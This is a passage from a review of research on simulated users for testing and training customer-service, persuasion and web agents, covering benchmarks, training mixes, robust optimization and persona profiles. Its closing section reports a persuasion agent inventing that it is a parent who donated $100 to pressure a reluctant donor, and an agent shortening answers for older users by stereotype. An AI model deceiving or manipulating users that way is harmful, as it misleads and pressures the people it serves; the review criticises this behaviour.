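In customer service, for example, impatient simulated users fare worse than patient ones, but none of these studies measures whether the gap is as large among real people. That comparison would be the most direct test of the gaps between persona categories.

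### Better simulated users

One reply to these findings is that researchers should train simulated users on real conversations instead of asking a general-purpose model to play a role. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 8,040 customer-service conversations from a mobile app, where success meant the customer leaving contact details. In the test conversations, 51% of real customers left their details. General-purpose models without special training, playing the same customers, did so in 6% to 80% of conversations.

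In training, the model first learns to imitate real customers' messages. It then holds whole conversations and earns a reward if the simulated customer's interest in the offer follows a similar path to the real customer's and ends at the same level. The comparison allows for differences in pace, since one customer may lose interest in two messages and another in five.

The trained model was better than any alternative at predicting which customers would leave their details. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 11.4 points higher than the next best. It also came closest to the real success rates within 762 groups of customers with similar needs and personalities. Tests with personas usually lack this kind of check. Human judges could barely tell the model's conversations from real ones.

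TRACER, however, learned from customers' responses to the service they actually received, and its main test used the same agent that the company had deployed. Its simulated customers may be less accurate in predicting how customers will respond to a new agent, which is what developers need to know. Training a model specifically to simulate users doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that others had trained to simulate users or sound human, and these scored between 47 and 67, below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

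Another approach is to give the simulated user less freedom. In *τ-bench*, the simulated user can steer the conversation and decides when to end it. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on the full set of retail tasks. Its success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, though they couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training. In the cooking game, the agent succeeded in 21 to 29% of episodes with three strong models as the user, but in only 2% with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

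Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, designed a simulated user to reduce this dependence. Each of their 516 tasks, set in imitations of everyday apps, leaves out information that the agent must get from the user. The simulated user has a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent asks something on the list, the user gives the listed answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. Using a different model to simulate the user can change the wording but has much less influence over what the agent learns.

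This makes failures easier to attribute to the agent, but it also makes the simulation less realistic. Unlike real people, the simulated user can't forget a detail or answer a different question from the one the agent asked. The design is therefore better for testing whether an agent asks the right questions than for predicting how often it will succeed with the public.

### Finding failures instead of estimating rates

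Simulated users can reveal a fault in an agent even if they aren't typical of real users, as long as they do something a person might plausibly do. A developer can read the conversation and judge whether the user's messages are believable and whether the agent should have coped. Estimating the agent's success rate requires simulated users who cause each kind of difficulty about as often as real people do.

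In *AppWorld-UL*, GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks in the normal test, but 78.1% when it started with the knowledge missing from the requests. Much of the difficulty was therefore in dealing with the user, and developers can work on that weakness without knowing how often real requests are incomplete.

Zheng and colleagues likewise schedule mistakes for their simulated cooks, such as leaving food unattended, to cover a range of mistakes and not to match how often people make them. In 55 games that people played without help, eight of the ten scheduled types occurred. But people also did 51 things outside the list, mostly fumbling with the controls. Researchers can't test whether an agent helps with such fumbling by using a simulated user that issues perfect commands.

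Success in simulation is therefore weaker evidence than failure. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent got the details of an action wrong with 32% of simulated customers, but with 46% of real AAVE speakers aged 55 and over. Developers who relied on the simulation would have underestimated this problem for the people it affected most.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers should report whether agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues could check this, because the participants in each study dealt with only one agent. A simulation that overstates every agent's success by ten points would still rank them correctly, but one that favors agents suited to polite and talkative customers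 would rank them incorrectly.

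## Ways to make agents work for more kinds of users

When tests show that an agent serves some users badly, its developers can change its training, tell it more about the user, or help it keep track of the task. Researchers have tried all three, and the results so far favor varied training and keeping good track of the task over guessing users' personalities.

### Practice with many simulated users

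PPDPP, the haggling and fundraising agent, trained its planner with a single simulated user, and its results improved mostly with certain personalities. Zhang and colleagues built a successor, TRIP, which trains with 40 simulated users spread evenly over the 20 persona categories. Before each TRIP message, GPT-3.5 uses the conversation to estimate the user's aim, such as a seller's target price, and the user's likely next move. The planner then picks a tactic based on these estimates and the conversation.

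The planner starts by imitating human conversations and then has 1,000 practice conversations, each with one of the 40 users. The rewards are simple:

- A donation earns 1, and a deal earns its sale-to-list ratio.
- A failed conversation costs 1.
- Every exchange costs 0.1.

A donation on the fourth exchange is therefore worth about 0.6, and a failure after ten exchanges is worth about −2. Even a deal at the seller's full price on the last exchange, worth −1, is better than no deal.

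After each conversation, a standard method called REINFORCE adjusts the planner's parameters θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π is the probability the planner gave to its chosen tactic a in situation s, R is the total reward from that exchange to the end of the conversation, and α is the step size. A positive R makes the tactic more likely in similar situations, and a negative R makes it less likely. (The paper's equation has a minus sign, which would do the opposite and is presumably a mistake.) A planner with one practice partner learns whatever works on that partner, but with 40, a tactic that works on only some of them earns mixed rewards, so the planner does best if it learns to judge from the conversation when to use that tactic.

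TRIP persuaded 55% of simulated donors, compared with 32% for PPDPP, and reached a deal with 69% of sellers, compared with 59%. It also got lower prices in completed deals, with an average sale-to-list ratio of 0.59 to PPDPP's 0.54. At those ratios, the $285 road bike would cost about $200 instead of $208. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as balanced across persona categories. TRIP also ordered its tactics more similarly for users with the same persona than for users with different personas, while PPDPP did the reverse.

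Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with fewer practice users or without the guesses about the user, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Practice users | Guesses the user's aims | Donors persuaded | Deals reached | Sale-to-list ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PPDPP) | No | 32.3% | 58.6% | 0.31 |
| 1 | Yes | 44.0% | 57.7% | 0.35 |
| 10 | No | 47.0% | 63.8% | 0.35 |
| 10 | Yes | 47.3% | 67.0% | 0.35 |
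| 40 | No | 51.3% | 69.9% | 0.39 |
| 40 (TRIP) | Yes | 55.3% | 68.9% | 0.41 |

An agent that practiced with 40 users, without any guessing, persuaded 19 percentage points more of the donors than PPDPP did. Guessing added 12 points on its own, but only four when combined with practice with the 40 users. With 300 test donors, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about four points, so the 19-point gain is unlikely to be chance, but the four-point gain could be. In haggling, guessing made no clear difference to the number of deals. Variety in training seems to account for most of the improvement, although a second training run might shift any of these figures by a few points.

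Practicing with varied users slows learning at first. For about the first 400 practice conversations, the versions with several users lagged behind PPDPP. The version with 40 users overtook PPDPP after about 500. PPDPP's haggling got worse after about 600, perhaps because the planner had begun to fit the quirks of its only practice partner.

The idea predates TRIP. *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), which Zhang and colleagues cite, used several simulated users to train agents for ordinary, cooperative tasks.

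TRIP's training and test users came from the same 20 categories, and GPT-3.5 played them all, so the results don't show how well TRIP would work with an unfamiliar kind of user. Zhang and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers talk to the agents, and TRIP did better than both PPDPP and the plain agent. But they collected only 50 conversations per agent, so the margin of error on a difference between two success rates is about ±20 points.

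### Whether the practice helps with people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training more rigorously in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. Then 283 people did a writing task with two of the resulting assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

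Training an assistant in conversations with a language model that simply played a user did not help, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original in 50.6% of comparisons. That figure was 58.1% when the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real people's chatbot messages.

Suh and colleagues tested personas only on a benchmark drawn from real requests, not in their study with people. An assistant trained with simulated users given personas such as "be impatient" beat the original assistant 61% of the time, compared with 55% for one trained with the plain role-player and 68% for one trained with the fine-tuned user. The persona-trained assistant did no better than one whose simulated users opened with a real person's first message (51%). Using a larger model to play the personas didn't help, but using a larger model for the fine-tuned user did.

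One of their checks is directly relevant to TRIP. When tested with the persona users from its own training, the persona-trained assistant scored 83.8 out of 100, one point below the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. With a new simulated user, fine-tuned on a separate set of real conversations, it scored 76.8, six points below the other assistant's 82.8. A developer who tests an agent only on the simulated users it trained with would miss most of that gap.

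*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a compromise in which a language model still plays personas, but real conversations determine which ones. A program writes ten personas for each task. One score measures how human the resulting conversations look on 19 features, such as message length and how often the user pushes back. Another measures how well the personas cover the range of real users. A language model rewrites the program for up to 70 rounds to raise both scores.

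The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 4 31B on equal amounts of data from successful customer-service conversations, one with only the benchmark's usual cooperative users and the other with some of the evolved personas mixed in. On retail tasks with τ-Trait's skeptical, confused, impatient and incoherent users, the second copy's success rate was 17% higher in relative terms than the first's.

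Thirty-six people also had 239 conversations with the two agents:

| | Cooperative users only | With evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Users thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per conversation | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The 23% gain in success reported in the abstract is relative. The absolute gain is seven percentage points, which is only about one standard error with about 120 conversations per agent. The drop in unwanted actions is nearly two standard errors. Conversations also grew longer, which may suit a cautious customer better than one in a hurry.

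Both studies depend on real conversations, which a company launching a new service does not have. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used 495 conversations for retail and airline customers alone.

### Changing the mix of training conversations

Many companies fine-tune a small model on records of successful conversations because it is cheaper to run. Shim and colleagues examined what happens to difficult customers when those records contain only cooperative ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,308 successful travel-booking conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and simulated users, and compared three mixes of the same total size:

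| Training conversations | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digressing | Impatient | Incomplete messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Even mix | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 | 86.9 |
| Extra incomplete messages | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

The even mix was 40% cooperative conversations and 15% for each difficult behavior. Training on this mix raised success with every kind of customer, including cooperative ones, even though it included 60% fewer cooperative conversations. The largest gain, 24 points, was with customers who made impossible requests. An agent trained only on cooperative customers had no examples of anyone declining a request, and it repeatedly looked up the same documentation, 1.86 times per conversation with these customers compared with 0.07 with cooperative ones.

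Incomplete messages remained the weakest category, so Shim and colleagues doubled their share to 30% and cut the other three difficult behaviors to 10% each. The worst-category success rate rose from 78.4% to 82.3%, while the average barely changed. This looks like a good change for anyone who cares about a minimum standard, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with 356 conversations per category, so the gain would be about 14 conversations, or 1.3 standard errors even if all the conversations were independent.

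Shim and colleagues suggest the even mix as a default, and extra weight where results for every kind of customer must reach a minimum. The remedy takes little extra work because the amount of training data stays the same and only the simulated customers change. But the same software simulated the difficult customers for both training and testing, so the agent may have learned only how this software presents impossible requests.

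### Training for the worst-served category

A method called group distributionally robust optimization adjusts the mix automatically. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss, a measure of its errors. This method minimizes the loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

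L is the loss in group g, and q is the weight on that group. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. According to *CTC-DRO* (2025), which applies the method to gaps between languages in speech recognition, the usual algorithm comes from Sagawa and colleagues. It alternates between shifting weight toward groups with high losses and changing the model to lower the weighted loss.

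The weights can swing wildly if one group takes everything. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) therefore subtracts a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and equal weights, which grows as the weights become more uneven. With that penalty, the weights that maximize the expression are

$$q_g = \frac{e^{L_g/\lambda}}{\sum_h e^{L_h/\lambda}}$$

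A large λ keeps the weights nearly equal, and a λ near zero puts everything on the worst group.

Using the failure rates from Shim and colleagues' experiment in place of losses illustrates the effect. With λ = 0.1, impossible requests would get 64% of the weight and incomplete messages 20% for the agent trained only on cooperative customers. For the agent trained on the even mix, incomplete messages, the category Shim and colleagues chose to boost by hand, would get the most weight, at 41%. Actual training would use errors in predicting the next word or action instead of failure rates, so the weights would differ.

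There seem to be no published tests of this method on conversational agents with persona categories. The closest work covers parts of the problem:

- Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025), bring it to the training of language models on human preferences.
- *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (2022) extends it to sequences of decisions by an agent that is unsure which group of tasks it faces, much as a customer-service agent is unsure what kind of customer it has.
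- *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) deals with examples whose group is uncertain. A customer who is probably impatient, with a chance of 70%, would count 0.7 toward the impatient group.

TRIP would be a natural place to try this. It draws its practice users based on how common each persona is, but it could instead draw more often from the personas it is failing with.

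But like the worst-category success rate, the method can give too much influence to a category that is hard for any agent. Training works well for agents dealing with Shim and colleagues' customers who make impossible requests, but it would not help with a seller whose instructions tell him never to lower the price. For both the method and the measure, it would help to compare an agent's result in each category with the best agent's result there.

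### Telling the agent who the user is

Retraining takes data and computing power. A cheaper idea is to describe the user in the agent's instructions.

Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p2*, tried this with telecom and retail tasks, in text and by voice. In one condition the agent received a fixed description of the user's persona. In another, the agent's own model read the last 16 messages and rated the user on age, gender, technical skill, how clearly the user expressed things and similar points. It updated this profile after every three new messages from the user. The overall scores, which combine several measures on a scale where higher is better, were:

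| Domain | Model judging the conversations | No description | Fixed persona | Inferred profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | GPT-4.1 | 0.437 | 0.396 | 0.420 |
| Telecom | GPT-5 | 0.459 | 0.409 | 0.428 |
| Retail | GPT-4.1 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.481 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.473 | 0.441 | 0.484 |

The inferred profile raised success by about 0.01 in retail and lowered it by about 0.02 to 0.03 in telecom. The fixed persona was worse than no description in three of the four rows. It lowered success for telecom users who knew little about the subject, although a description might be expected to help them. Purwar and Choudhary suggest that such users need different help at different moments, which a fixed label can't reflect.

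None of these differences is well established. When grading the same conversations, GPT-5 gave success rates up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1 did, and both models were inconsistent about whether transferring a customer with a locked SIM card counted as success. The paper's text and tables also conflict on safety. According to the text, the agent in telecom asked for confirmation less often when it had the inferred profile, but according to the tables it asked more often.

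The clearest test comes from Li and colleagues, who studied agents that operate a web browser. Averaged over nine models, task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 when personas made the same requests in their own words. For GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 0.675 to 0.434. Showing Astra the user's profile made no clear difference on tasks that change something on a website, and it lowered completion by a further 2.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 5.1) on tasks that involved finding information.

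Making Astra ask a question first didn't help either, as completion for the persona requests went from 0.434 to 0.421.

Li and colleagues examined why agents lost points, and their findings suggest why both remedies failed. Of 1,230 persona runs that scored below the original request, only 17% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. In 60%, the agent had acted on what the user said and got it wrong, which a profile can't fix. Questions could have helped with the unmentioned requirements, but only 24% of the 609 questions that agents asked in the main experiment concerned one. In another 11% of the runs, the agent stopped because the user had asked to review the work first, and it lost points even though stopping was the right thing to do.

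### Keeping track of the task

If agents mostly fail on things the user has already told them, keeping better track of the conversation may help them more than a better picture of the user. *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* supports this. Zhang, Ling and colleagues compared agents that enroll sellers on a platform, using simulated sellers designed to provoke five kinds of failure. The plain agent reached the goal 39% of the time, an agent told to reason step by step did so 50% of the time, and agents that tracked the state of the conversation did so 75 to 77% of the time.

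An agent can work for more kinds of users if it keeps an explicit record of what appears to be settled. When a customer is returning a water bottle, for example, the record might contain his name and the item but not yet the order number or his consent to the refund. If he digresses or loses his temper, the record doesn't change, so the agent can ask for what is still missing without having to determine whether he is neurotic or just busy.

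The 37-point advantage (p < 0.001 in another version of the abstract) was about the same for stronger and weaker models. If that holds elsewhere, switching to a stronger model won't close the gap. But the sellers were built to make agents fail, perhaps partly by making them lose track of the conversation, so the gain is probably smaller with ordinary users. The abstracts also don't report the gain by type of seller. State tracking is still the most promising of the low-effort remedies, because it requires no retraining and no guesses about the user.

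### Stereotyping and manipulation

Adapting to an inferred personality raises an ethical problem, and its benefit is uncertain. An agent that guesses someone's age from a few messages may treat that person as a typical member of the age group. In Li and colleagues' experiment, when Astra could see the user's profile, it wrote shorter answers for older users and longer ones for experts, and older users' completion on information tasks fell by seven points (95% interval 2.5 to 11.5). This was the largest drop among four groups, but it remains statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of four groups. Astra apparently followed a stereotype that older people want less information, and left out some of what they had asked for.

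Training on simulated users can also introduce stereotypes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that personas may encode them, and an agent trained with stereotyped simulations of pensioners will learn to serve the stereotype instead of real pensioners.

Manipulation is a greater worry in persuasion. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a "neurotic" user says that donating isn't his business and that other people are richer. TRIP asks how much he spends each day on extras such as coffee. When he answers that he has his own children to support, TRIP replies that "as a parent myself" it has given $100 to the cause. Both claims are false, since TRIP is a language model. The paper presents this as successful tailoring and cites research suggesting that neurotic people are easily influenced by other people's experiences.

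Nothing in TRIP's training discourages such a reply. Its list of tactics includes telling a personal story, and a donation earns the full reward even if the story is false or the user later regrets donating. A higher success rate with neurotic donors may therefore mean that the agent has learned to pressure them.

One reply is that ignoring the person isn't respectful either. PPDPP's assurance about the charity's finances ignored what the same man had said. Good teachers and shop assistants adapt all the time, and a beginner who gets a plain explanation has no reason to complain. An agent should adapt only in ways it could openly explain to the user. It can tell a beginner, "You said this is new to you, so I'll go one step at a time," and the approach works just as well. Mentioning an invented child would stop working as soon as the user knew why the agent had done it.

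That reply works well for customer service, where both sides want the same outcome, but it doesn't justify TRIP as designed. Removing the guesses about the user would reduce performance only slightly, since practice with 40 users achieved most of the gain without them. But the planner could still learn from the conversation alone which users give in to a touching story, so the developers would also have to forbid false claims and change what the training rewards. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a move from rewarding only task success to using separate reward models for other aspects of a conversation, so a penalty for deception is at least technically feasible.

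An agent can more easily avoid stereotyping users if it responds to what they have said or done in the conversation, such as asking what a term means, and leaves age and gender out of its profile of them. When it guesses, for example that a user wants a short answer, it can say so and offer a longer one.
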